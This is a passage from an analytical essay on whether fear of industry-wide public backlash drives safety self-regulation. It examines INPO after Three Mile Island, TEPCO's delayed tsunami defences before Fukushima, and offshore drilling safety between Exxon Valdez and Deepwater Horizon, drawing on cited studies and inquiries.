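Third-party certification made it possible to test whether weak enforcement had been the problem. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in accidents after 2005 at member and non-member plants. They found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution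 Abatement Programs*, made the same comparison for emissions at 821 plants and found no discernible effect either.

The accident result may partly reflect small numbers. The 2014 draft, which used a somewhat larger sample, contained only 150 accidents in 16 years, and member plants had none in 2004 or 2009, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect. The draft's explanation was that every plant already has its own reasons to follow safety rules, which leaves auditors with little to add. That doesn't work for emissions, where firms have much less reason to act on their own and an outside check ought to have mattered more. A more likely reason is that the auditors examined whether a firm had the required management practices, and a plant can have a good procedure for reducing its waste without reducing it by much.

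## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The electric companies with American nuclear reactors set up much stricter self-regulation than the chemical makers' Responsible Care, and they began planning it within weeks of an accident at another company's plant. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained from the reactor, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Some radioactive gas escaped, but the containment building held and nobody died.

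Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake that the Three Mile Island crew later made, but their reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book that draws on well over one hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. Fear of a disaster, when no American reactor had yet had one, had not persuaded the companies even to warn each other about a faulty valve.

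### What the accident cost the other operators

In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) put the cost of the accident at over $4 billion, including the clean-up and litigation. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Compensation to the public therefore made up less than 2% of the total.

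The accident began costing other companies money almost at once. That spring the NRC had them shut down their Babcock & Wilcox reactors for modifications, including three owned by Duke Power in South Carolina. The agency then ordered new equipment and training at every plant, and became willing to keep unsafe plants closed for years. State commissions, which set electricity prices, grew less willing to let companies charge customers for the extra costs. Companies cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, some for plants that were nearly complete.

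To estimate the loss to reactors that were already running, Rust and Rothwell modelled an operator who decides each month whether to run the plant, stop it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. They then worked out what profits would make the operators' actual decisions sensible before and after the accident. By this estimate, reactors lost over 90% of their expected future profits. The accident was probably not the only cause, because fossil fuels were also getting cheaper, and orders for new reactors had slowed before 1979 as demand for electricity fell short of forecasts. The shared backlash was still very large, since even a much smaller loss would have been far more than any court could have charged companies that had done nothing wrong.

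### Founding the institute

The companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, explained why at a public meeting with the regulator in March 1980, transcribed in NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said that by April and May 1979 many in the industry saw they needed a way to help one another with safety. He said they had treated safety as a matter of complying with regulations, and had learned that it was not. "We now clearly understand our interdependence one with the other," he said.

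The dates are better evidence than Lee's words. When the presidential commission on the accident recommended in October 1979 that the industry set and police its own standards, the companies had already been at work for months. A planning note from that summer, kept by the NRC, records that the organisers wanted about 200 staff and still had to win over the utilities' chief executives. They also expected a new mutual insurance scheme to be open only to INPO's members. INPO opened in December 1979, and by the end of 1980 every company running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

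The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was cheap at first. Its 1980 budget was $11 million, or roughly $160,000 for each of the 70 or so reactors then running. President Carter had also urged the state commissions to let companies recover safety spending quickly, so customers would pay for much of it. A firm that can pass on the cost of safety will spend more on it, whether or not it fears a backlash.

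### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. By 2010 a team had around 20 people, a third of them permanent staff, a third on loan from other companies for up to two years, and the rest borrowed for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's records, two weeks on site and up to two writing the report. They watched the operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how managers responded to mistakes. Borrowed inspectors took ideas back to their own plants, and INPO sent useful lessons to all its members without naming the plant.

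INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, and does not make the grades public. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and reads out every grade. In 2010, 26 attended. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had problems serious enough to shut it down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterward, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

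This secrecy makes INPO hard to judge from outside, but it also separates the inspections from publicity, since a company cannot advertise a confidential grade. INPO also does not lobby. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the commission on the 2010 BP oil spill that it could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. The industry kept lobbying through its trade associations, so the companies still paid for deflection, but not out of the inspection budget.

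Insurance makes it costly to ignore INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require every owner to carry insurance for cleaning up its own site after an accident, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. Only one insurer, a mutual company owned by the industry, sells this coverage. It charges less for plants with good grades and expects its customers to join INPO or arrange equally strict oversight. No customer has ever tried the alternative. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but an operator that left could lose the insurance the NRC requires.

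The NRC's power to close plants backs INPO's efforts. When a plant does not deal with serious problems that INPO has found, INPO tells the NRC. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors complained about Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's response did not satisfy them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several senior executives lost their jobs. Chemical makers that ignored Responsible Care faced no comparable consequences.

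### Paying for another operator's accident

Federal law also gives every operator a direct financial stake in the others. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets a liability cap for nuclear accidents. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the payments work:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site that had the accident | Up to $500 million |
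| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | Up to $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, taking the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything beyond that | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident, and here they would pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor.

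Under the rule, the owner of a single reactor that caused $15.5 billion of damage would contribute $158 million to the second layer, about 1% of the total and the same amount as the owner of an uninvolved reactor. On its own, this weakens the owner's reason to prevent the accident, but it gives the other owners a strong reason to make sure that somebody is inspecting the plant. The payments therefore resemble shared backlash, except that an owner can look up the amount in advance.

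The premiums that reactor owners faced for accidents elsewhere cannot explain why the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for such an accident, and Three Mile Island did not exhaust the first layer of insurance, then $140 million. Congress later raised the premiums, but no accident has ever triggered them. The companies were far more worried about losing their licences and their customers' support.

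Critics call the cap on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy. Damage from the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $90 billion, while the American cap for an accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, noted that by 2004 some reactors belonged to limited liability companies. A subsidiary that owns one plant and little else may not have enough assets to pay what it owes after an accident.

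### The safety record since 1980

Most studies of reactor safety count unplanned shutdowns because meltdowns are too rare to provide enough data. Many of these shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods drop into the core within seconds to stop the reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but it also puts heavy stress on the equipment and relies on other safety systems that can fail.

In *Learning by accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied 47 plants that were running before 1976. They followed 5,349 periods of operation from 1976 to 1991 and estimated the risk at any given moment that a running plant would have to stop unexpectedly. They allowed for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous stoppage, because reactors are more likely to break down just after major repairs. The table shows their results alongside other indicators.

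| Indicator | Before or soon after the accident | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an unplanned stoppage, with 1976–79 set at 1 | 0.80 in 1980–85 | 0.51 in 1986–91 | David and colleagues |
| Average period of operation between stoppages | 26 days in 1976–79 | 53 days in 1986–91 | David and colleagues |
| Unplanned automatic scrams per plant per year | 7.4 in 1980 | 1.6 in 1990 | Rust and Rothwell |
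| Full-scale control room simulators | 12 in 1979 | 71 in 1988 | David and colleagues |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum | 63% in the 1980s | 91% in 2010 | World Nuclear News |

Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level by 2010. The companies spent money on prevention. Training staff increased eightfold between 1979 and 1989 while the number of reactors rose by 66%, so the number of trainers per reactor grew nearly fivefold.

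The improvement came mainly at the worst plants. Of the 15 with the highest risk of a stoppage before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest risk. Some of this could be chance, because plants that have had a run of bad luck tend to do better afterwards. David and colleagues thought this was unlikely, since the best plants did not get correspondingly worse.

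Stoppages are an imperfect guide to the danger of a meltdown. In the years before the accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned stoppage was Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which had the same valve flaw as Unit 2, where the accident happened. Rust and Rothwell also found that forced stoppages became rarer but lasted longer, and that reactors spent a larger share of their time in them. The absence of a meltdown at an American reactor since 1979 is only weak evidence of safety. In 1986 the NRC put the chance of a severe accident over the following 20 years at 12%, so even on that rather pessimistic estimate, the most likely outcome was no severe accident.

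### Fear, federal rules and profit

After 1979, fear, federal rules and profit all gave operators reason to improve safety. INPO and the NRC's reforms began within months of each other, and both aimed to reduce scrams and improve training. David and colleagues say their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from these reforms, let alone from either one. They do give reasons to believe the reforms mattered. Plants normally improve fastest when they are young, yet these improved faster in their second decade, once the reforms had had time to work. But the NRC was also closing unsafe plants for years at a time in that period, so operators of bad plants had good reason to improve them even if they did not care what the public thought.

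Profit is the other rival explanation. A reactor costs a great deal to build and little to run, so every day it stands idle is expensive. David and colleagues estimated that fewer stoppages at the 27 plants with significant improvements saved $48 million a year in replacement electricity. More recently, an INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was under $1 million per reactor, so preventing one scram per reactor every ten years would cover it. A well-informed company might have joined for that reason alone, although none had thought of it before the accident.

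A change in the electricity market offers a way to study the effect of profit separately. From the late 1990s, several states stopped setting the price of power from generating plants, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the change at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors, although the estimates were imprecise. Some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Output also rose by about ten percentage points, according to earlier research that she cites.

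Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO, answered to the same regulator and would have suffered from the same public anger, so shared backlash can't explain a difference between them. Hausman attributes it to profit incentives, because the new owners kept whatever they earned from steady running, while utilities could often pass their costs on to customers. She warns that this incentive depends on a regulator able to shut unsafe plants, because otherwise an owner would lose little by running a dangerous one. The incentive may also disappear at a plant that is about to close, because it has no future profits to protect.

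Deregulation probably improved safety less than the earlier study found. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of such studies and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Still, competition does not appear to have made the reactors less safe. Neither study shows how much of the earlier improvement, which both groups of reactors shared, came from fear of backlash.

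The best evidence that fear motivated operators is the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Companies that had kept to themselves began letting people from other utilities inspect their plants before anyone ordered them to. Rees's interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* support this reading. As the title suggests, each operator's fate depended on the worst of the others. The people who built the new system were inclined to describe it as a moral awakening, but they had also watched their industry lose most of its prospects. No one knows what INPO would have achieved without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the two have always operated together.

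### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the core. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did.

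The leak had probably lasted for several years. INPO's teams inspected the plant during that time and federal inspectors worked there every day, but nobody recognised the damage. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators to check theirs. It wanted Davis-Besse to do so by the end of the year, and its staff had drafted an order to close the plant. The company asked to wait until the plant next stopped to refuel, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed largely to spare the company the expense. In 2006 the company paid $28 million and accepted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

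Every incentive was present at Davis-Besse, including the memory of Three Mile Island, which had begun with the same kind of valve failure that Davis-Besse had in 1977. The profit motive, which helped to reduce breakdowns elsewhere, worked against safety here, because a company that makes money from steady running is reluctant to stop a reactor to look for a problem that may not exist. The company concealed the damage, a form of deflection that succeeded for a few months. It lost far more in the end, because the plant stayed shut for two years.

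There were other lapses. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not made, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had decided on some of them as early as 1978. One concerned the emergency sumps, which collect spilled cooling water after a leak so that pumps can send it back to the reactor. The sump problem had returned four times since the agency declared it solved. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* links the decline in enforcement to pressure from Congress in the 1990s. Much of the operators' fear had come from political attention, which by then had turned against the regulator.

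### Why fear had more effect here

The industry was small enough that its leaders knew one another. Twenty-six chief executives could meet in one room and remember who had received a bad grade the year before. Companies also could not hide or move a reactor. Utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so a company lost nothing by teaching another to run its plant better, whereas chemical firms compete for customers and must be careful about antitrust law.

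The NRC could close any plant, and operators had seen it do so. This solved the free-riding problem that defeats most voluntary schemes, because a company that ignored INPO risked a visit from the NRC. INPO in turn could find problems that federal inspectors missed, since its teams included people who ran similar reactors. The NRC's chairman told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

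Above all, the backlash had already happened, and it had hurt companies that had no accident. Duke Power had seen what an accident in Pennsylvania could do to a reactor in South Carolina. In the two decades before 1979, when the industry could only imagine such a backlash, it had created nothing like INPO.

These conditions are weaker for the companies now developing small reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine firms in a federal programme to start up new designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although others said they might. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee such reactors. The NRC also planned to inspect existing plants less often, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture was strong.

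Price-Anderson also requires less of these companies. As of early 2025, owners of reactors below 100 megawatts paid no retrospective premiums and needed at most $74 million of liability insurance, with the government covering further damage up to $560 million. Most of these companies also have no running plants to lose in a backlash. But the public may not distinguish a start-up's reactor from a utility's, so established operators could face a backlash over an accident at a company that INPO had never inspected.

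## Tokyo Electric Power before Fukushima

American operators reacted to Three Mile Island by letting outsiders inspect their plants. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, also feared public anger, but it later said this fear was one reason it delayed precautions.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, while the ground around the first four reactors was at 10 metres. Seawater destroyed most of the generators and electrical equipment, cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

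### The 2008 estimate

TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile reached nearby in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for calculating tsunami heights, which increased the figure to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. That July the government's earthquake research office warned that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded a large tsunami.

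In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators to recheck their plants, allowing for even very unlikely tsunamis. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, uses evidence from later trials to show that TEPCO's civil engineers had decided by the end of 2007 that they must use the government's forecast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary ran the calculation and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres.

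The engineers began to plan a breakwater and a sea wall, and took the estimate to their superiors. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second in command, later told prosecutors he had thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave. His boss, Masao Yoshida, who would run the plant during the disaster, thought academics could call such a wave possible but that this was no basis for a design. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast and, until it answered, to keep the existing design height.

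Muto postponed the tsunami work without rejecting it outright. Makoto Takao, who managed the work, said in court that he "lost heart", and another manager saw the decision as "buying time". But some of those who disagreed with Muto thought there was still time. One of Takao's subordinates expected the study to confirm the estimate and thought TEPCO would build the defences a little later.

In 2009 the company turned down the engineers' proposal for a team drawn from several departments. It did not form one until August 2010, seven months before the tsunami. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists other opportunities the company missed.

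| Year | Warning | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A flood at the Le Blayais plant in France cut off its power | Studied the cause of the flood but not the consequences of losing power |
| 2002 | The American regulator ordered plants to prepare for the loss of a large part of the site | Overlooked the measures, although its staff visited American plants |
| 2004 | The Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at the Madras plant in India | Reviewed the waterproofing of its pumps but took no immediate action |
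| 2006 | A trainee at headquarters worked out what a higher tsunami would do to one reactor and suggested remedies | Did not seriously consider them |

### What TEPCO admitted

TEPCO first maintained that its staff could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. The government then took a majority of the company's shares, and a new president set up a task force to reform the nuclear division. In a paper dated 12 October 2012, which TEPCO gave to its outside monitors, the task force accepted that the company could have taken precautions and listed the reasons it had not (TEPCO 2012).

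The task force gave separate reasons for two kinds of precaution. The first was protection against a severe accident from any cause, such as spare power supplies and other ways of cooling a reactor. TEPCO had added nothing important of this kind after 2002, and the task force gave six reasons, three of which were fears. TEPCO thought that admitting a need for such measures would help people who were suing it, and that the measures would "exacerbate siting community and public anxiety and add momentum to anti-nuclear movements". It also had a "latent fear" that it would have to shut its plants until the work was complete. The other three reasons were complacency, too much paperwork and a weak ability to propose quick solutions.

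Tsunami defences were the second kind, and fear was one of five reasons. The company had feared that disclosing its tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* combined the two lists, so that fear of the anti-nuclear movement seemed to explain the missing sea wall directly. The October paper did not make that direct link, but the reform plan of March 2013 came close. According to the plan, staff had assumed that merely acknowledging the need for tsunami defences "would mean that the current power station is unsafe", and that local communities and regulators would then demand excessive measures.

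A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament, with the power to demand documents, had reported much of this three months before the task force did. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), TEPCO resisted new rules because they would have "interfered with plant operations and weakened their stance in potential lawsuits". It lobbied through the electricity companies' federation, which pressed harder after 2010, when regulators began to favour compulsory measures against severe accidents. At its risk management meetings, TEPCO discussed the loss of public trust and lower output from its reactors, but it never listed a severe accident as a risk.

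The government's own inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, also found that the risk from tsunamis had been underestimated for years, according to the introduction to PBS's interview with him, *Yotaro Hatamura*. Okuyama quotes the inquiry's criticism of a "vertically-segmented" workforce whose members lacked an overview of the whole plant. That criticism concerned TEPCO's handling of the accident, but the reform plan describes the same fault before the accident. The civil engineers who calculated wave heights had no training in how a flood could damage the reactors. The department that designed the equipment also overlooked the danger, and waited for the civil engineers to give it a wave height. Such poor communication could have delayed a sea wall even at a company that did not fear the public.

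In *Lessons From Fukushima*, Lukner and Sakaki (2013) compared these two inquiries with a private one and TEPCO's first report. They found that the four largely agreed on the basic problems, such as poor preparation and weak regulation, though TEPCO's report differed on some points.

### How an upgrade becomes an admission

Japan's operators and regulators had told the public for decades that nuclear power was safe. After such assurances, building a new sea wall suggests either that they were false or that the company is wasting money. Residents may ask why the reactors should keep running until the wall is finished, and opponents can use the company's own calculations in court. Precaution can then cause the same kinds of loss as backlash, even if no accident occurs.

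Opponents of the Ikata plant, in western Japan, had sued to cancel its licence. In 1992 the Supreme Court rejected their claim, but it held that courts should judge a plant's safety by current scientific knowledge, not by what was known when the government licensed it. New safety rules could therefore become evidence in court against old plants. The reform plan cites the Ikata case as a reason the electricity companies opposed compulsory measures against severe accidents. The Canadian chemical producers' lawyers had a similar worry when they advised against signing a safety promise.

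A small chance that safety work will itself provoke a backlash can discourage a firm from investing. Take again the invented firm that a disaster would cost $500 million in damages and $1,500 million in backlash. Spending $13.9 million a year on safety lowers its total expected cost from $40 million to $23.9 million a year, a saving of $16.1 million. Suppose that the safety work is visible and has a 1.1% chance each year of provoking the same $1,500 million of losses without any accident. That adds $16.5 million to the expected yearly cost, so the firm does better to spend nothing. If the chance is 2%, the same as the chance of a disaster at the neglected plant, the firm will spend nothing however large the backlash might be, because each extra million of backlash adds at least as much to the expected cost of acting as to the expected cost of doing nothing.

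TEPCO's managers thought a giant tsunami very unlikely. The company had never had a meltdown, but disclosure and shutdowns had hurt it. In 2002 the public learned that it had falsified inspection records, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were idle. In July 2007 an earthquake stopped the seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and none had restarted when Muto made his decision a year later.

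The 2002 scandal also affected where TEPCO directed its safety efforts. The reform plan describes thick manuals, records of every minor fault, and a quality system whose main purpose was to restore trust. These took up people and time without producing the improvements that could have prevented or limited the disaster. To make the nuclear division more open, TEPCO brought in managers from other departments and moved some reactor safety work out of one group so that a newcomer could run it. Public anger led the company to put more effort into preventing another scandal, but that effort did little to prevent an accident and may have weakened the staff responsible for reactor safety.

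### Onagawa and Tokai

Two other plants on the same coast survived the tsunami. Onagawa, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was built on ground 14.8 metres above the sea. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, chose that height before construction, after a former vice president had argued for extra protection. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, but the tsunami, about 13 metres high, still did not reach the main site. Tohoku Electric could choose high ground without admitting an earlier assurance was wrong, because it had not yet told anyone that a lower site was safe.

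The Tokai Daini plant, about 110 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, was already built when Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, then raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Some water got through holes that workers had not yet sealed, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. Because the prefecture had published the estimate, the company could present the higher wall as a response to official advice. The job was also much smaller than the one TEPCO faced.

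Lukner and Sakaki report that parliament's commission found that both plants were not properly prepared for tsunamis and called it a "lucky coincidence" that neither had a major accident. Two plants are too few to show that admission was the deciding factor, especially since the estimate for Fukushima Daiichi called for a far more expensive wall.

In 2002 TEPCO raised its pumps without any apparent fear of alarming its neighbours, because the Society of Civil Engineers had published a tsunami assessment method for every plant in the country. An upgrade that all operators make together does not imply that one plant is worse than the rest. Private inspection can also help, since a company can correct a fault found by INPO, the American operators' institute, without telling its neighbours.

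Firms also stop fearing that precautions will alarm people once a disaster has discredited their assurances of safety. By October 2012 TEPCO was publicising its work at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where it was building defences to about 15 metres above sea level and had placed generator trucks on high ground. It needed public consent to restart the reactors there, so visible precautions now helped it.

### Whether to believe the admission

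The people who wrote the admission had reasons to make it. They worked for a new president and could blame what the reform plan calls the "former nuclear power management". Their explanation is also fairly flattering, because it puts some of the blame on a public that supposedly expected zero risk. According to Okuyama, Takafumi Anegawa, the engineer behind the plan, thought TEPCO would never generate nuclear power again if it stood by its first report. Lukner and Sakaki attribute the company's change of position to public outcry.

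But TEPCO also had reason not to make the admission. Its public relations and planning departments fought Anegawa because admitting fault would hurt former executives, including the former chairman, who were likely to face lawsuits. Parliament's commission had also described the fear of lawsuits and shutdowns before TEPCO admitted to it, and had found the same attitude among regulators. In 2006 the government's Nuclear Safety Commission considered stronger emergency planning, but worried that residents who had repeatedly heard that the plants were safe would become alarmed and oppose a project to use plutonium fuel. The fear was therefore almost certainly real, but how much of the delay it caused is less clear.

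Cost is a simpler explanation. TEPCO estimated that the sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars, at a time when it was trying to cut costs. According to the reform plan, money went mainly to work that kept reactors running. Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of cheaper measures. The plan suggests that waterproofing the battery rooms and preparing backup power might have prevented the worst, at far less cost than a wall. Fear of alarming the neighbours does not explain the absence of these measures very well either, since they would have attracted little attention. Part of the answer is that staff believed only complete protection would satisfy communities and regulators, so partial measures seemed pointless. Lack of imagination and poor communication between departments probably account for the rest.

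The regulator made it easy for TEPCO to delay safety work. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that TEPCO had moved its deadline for finishing the safety recheck from June 2009 to January 2016 on its own authority, and that the regulator knew the company was putting off tsunami defences but gave no specific orders. The regulator had also asked operators to explain why they need not prepare for a long loss of power. A strict regulator could have ordered every operator to act, as the Society of Civil Engineers' method had in effect done in 2002, so that no company's safety work would look like an admission that its plant had been unsafe. The companies' lobbying against such orders was a form of deflection that protected them from lawsuits at the expense of safety.

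The managers' explanation was that they doubted the forecast, and Japanese courts have disagreed about how reasonable that doubt was. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees, because the real tsunami was so much larger than the estimated one that defences based on the estimate would probably have failed. A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. It found the forecast reliable enough to require action, and thought that waterproofing the main buildings could have prevented the disaster. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive on charges of criminal negligence. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned the award to TEPCO, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

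The later rulings favour the managers, but they address what the law could require of them, not why they waited. TEPCO's engineers thought the forecast good enough to start designing a wall. Doubt about the forecast and fear of a shutdown probably combined to cause the delay, because a manager who expects a warning to close the plant has a strong reason to ask for another study.

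## Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies had seen the backlash to a major spill two decades before Deepwater Horizon. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil along the coast. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven men. The well leaked for nearly three months and released almost 5 million barrels, nearly 20 times as much as the tanker had. The years between the two spills are a fair test of whether one firm's disaster makes other firms more careful.

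### What the Exxon Valdez taught other companies

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the presidential commission on the BP spill, puts Exxon's clean-up costs for the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill at about $2.1 billion and its settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments at a little over $1 billion. A jury also awarded private plaintiffs $5 billion in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court cut that to $507.5 million in 2008. Most of the money therefore paid for harm that Exxon had done. Just over half a billion dollars was purely punishment, and nearly all of that fell due 19 years after the Exxon Valdez spill.

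Exxon's investors saw little sign of a backlash either. *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011), a law review article that grew out of research for the commission, cites an estimate that shareholders lost between $4.7 billion and $11.3 billion. That is within the range of what the spill itself eventually cost. Drivers boycotted Exxon, but such boycotts tend to be brief and local.

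Competitors may even have gained from the Alaskan spill. A 1998 study by Patten and Nance, cited by the accounting researchers Heflin and Wallace in their working paper *The BP Oil Spill*, found that other oil companies' share prices rose after it. An executive at one of those companies could reasonably conclude that public anger would fall on whoever had the accident.

Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tankers and barges to have double hulls. The act makes whoever is responsible for a spill pay for the whole clean-up, even if nobody was careless. For other losses, such as a fisherman's income, it capped liability at $75 million for an offshore well. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and it does not limit fines or damages under state law. A public fund can pay up to $1 billion more for each spill.

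Exxon changed much more than its tankers. In 1992 it introduced a management system with 11 elements, covering everything from facility design to accident investigation, and applied it to all its operations. *House Hearing on the Oil Spill*, a post on the oil lobby's blog (Van Ryan, 2010), reports that Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told Congress in 2010 that the Exxon Valdez spill was the low point in the company's history and also a "turning point". The company reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. Tillerson had an obvious interest in distinguishing Exxon from BP at the hearing, but the system was already 18 years old. It is good evidence that a firm learns from its own disaster, but it doesn't show whether other drillers learned from Exxon's.

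### Deeper water and the same rules

The deepest wells in the Gulf of Mexico stood in about 6,000 feet of water in 1990 and nearly 10,000 feet during the 2000s, according to *Real-Time Economic Analysis and Policy Development* (Aldy, 2011), an essay by an economist who coordinated the White House's economic response to the BP spill. Safety rules changed much less. No federal rule specified how to cement a deepwater well or test whether the cement had sealed it, and both steps became crucial on the Deepwater Horizon.

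The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main oil industry lobby, also wrote the industry's technical standards, and the federal regulator adopted many of them as rules. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already manage. From the early 2000s the API resisted a federal rule that would have required every company to show that it had a complete safety management system, preferring its own voluntary version, published in 1993.

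Many of the same companies already worked under stricter rules elsewhere. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the British North Sea in 1988, Britain began to require a "safety case", a detailed account of how an operator will control the hazards of a particular installation. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Differences in the work may account for some of that gap, but regulation is a more likely explanation than fear of public anger. A multinational company has one reputation, so that fear should have made it about equally careful in both places.

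BP had recent accidents of its own. In 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Federal investigators found that in 2002 the company had considered removing the outdated equipment involved but decided against it, partly because of cost. In 2006 one of its Alaskan pipelines leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP meanwhile reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Its managers measured and rewarded the prevention of falls and sprains rather than explosions.

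Over the same decade, BP spent heavily on "Beyond Petroleum", a deflective advertising campaign that presented the company as environmentally friendly.

### What the companies spent

On 15 June 2010, with the well still flowing, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell and BP's American business testified before a House subcommittee chaired by Ed Markey. Markey said that the companies had made nearly $289 billion in profits over three years and spent $39 billion exploring for oil and gas, while their average investment in research on safety, accident prevention and spill response was $20 million a year, according to *Markey Holds Hearing with Top Oil CEOs* (2010), a release from his office.

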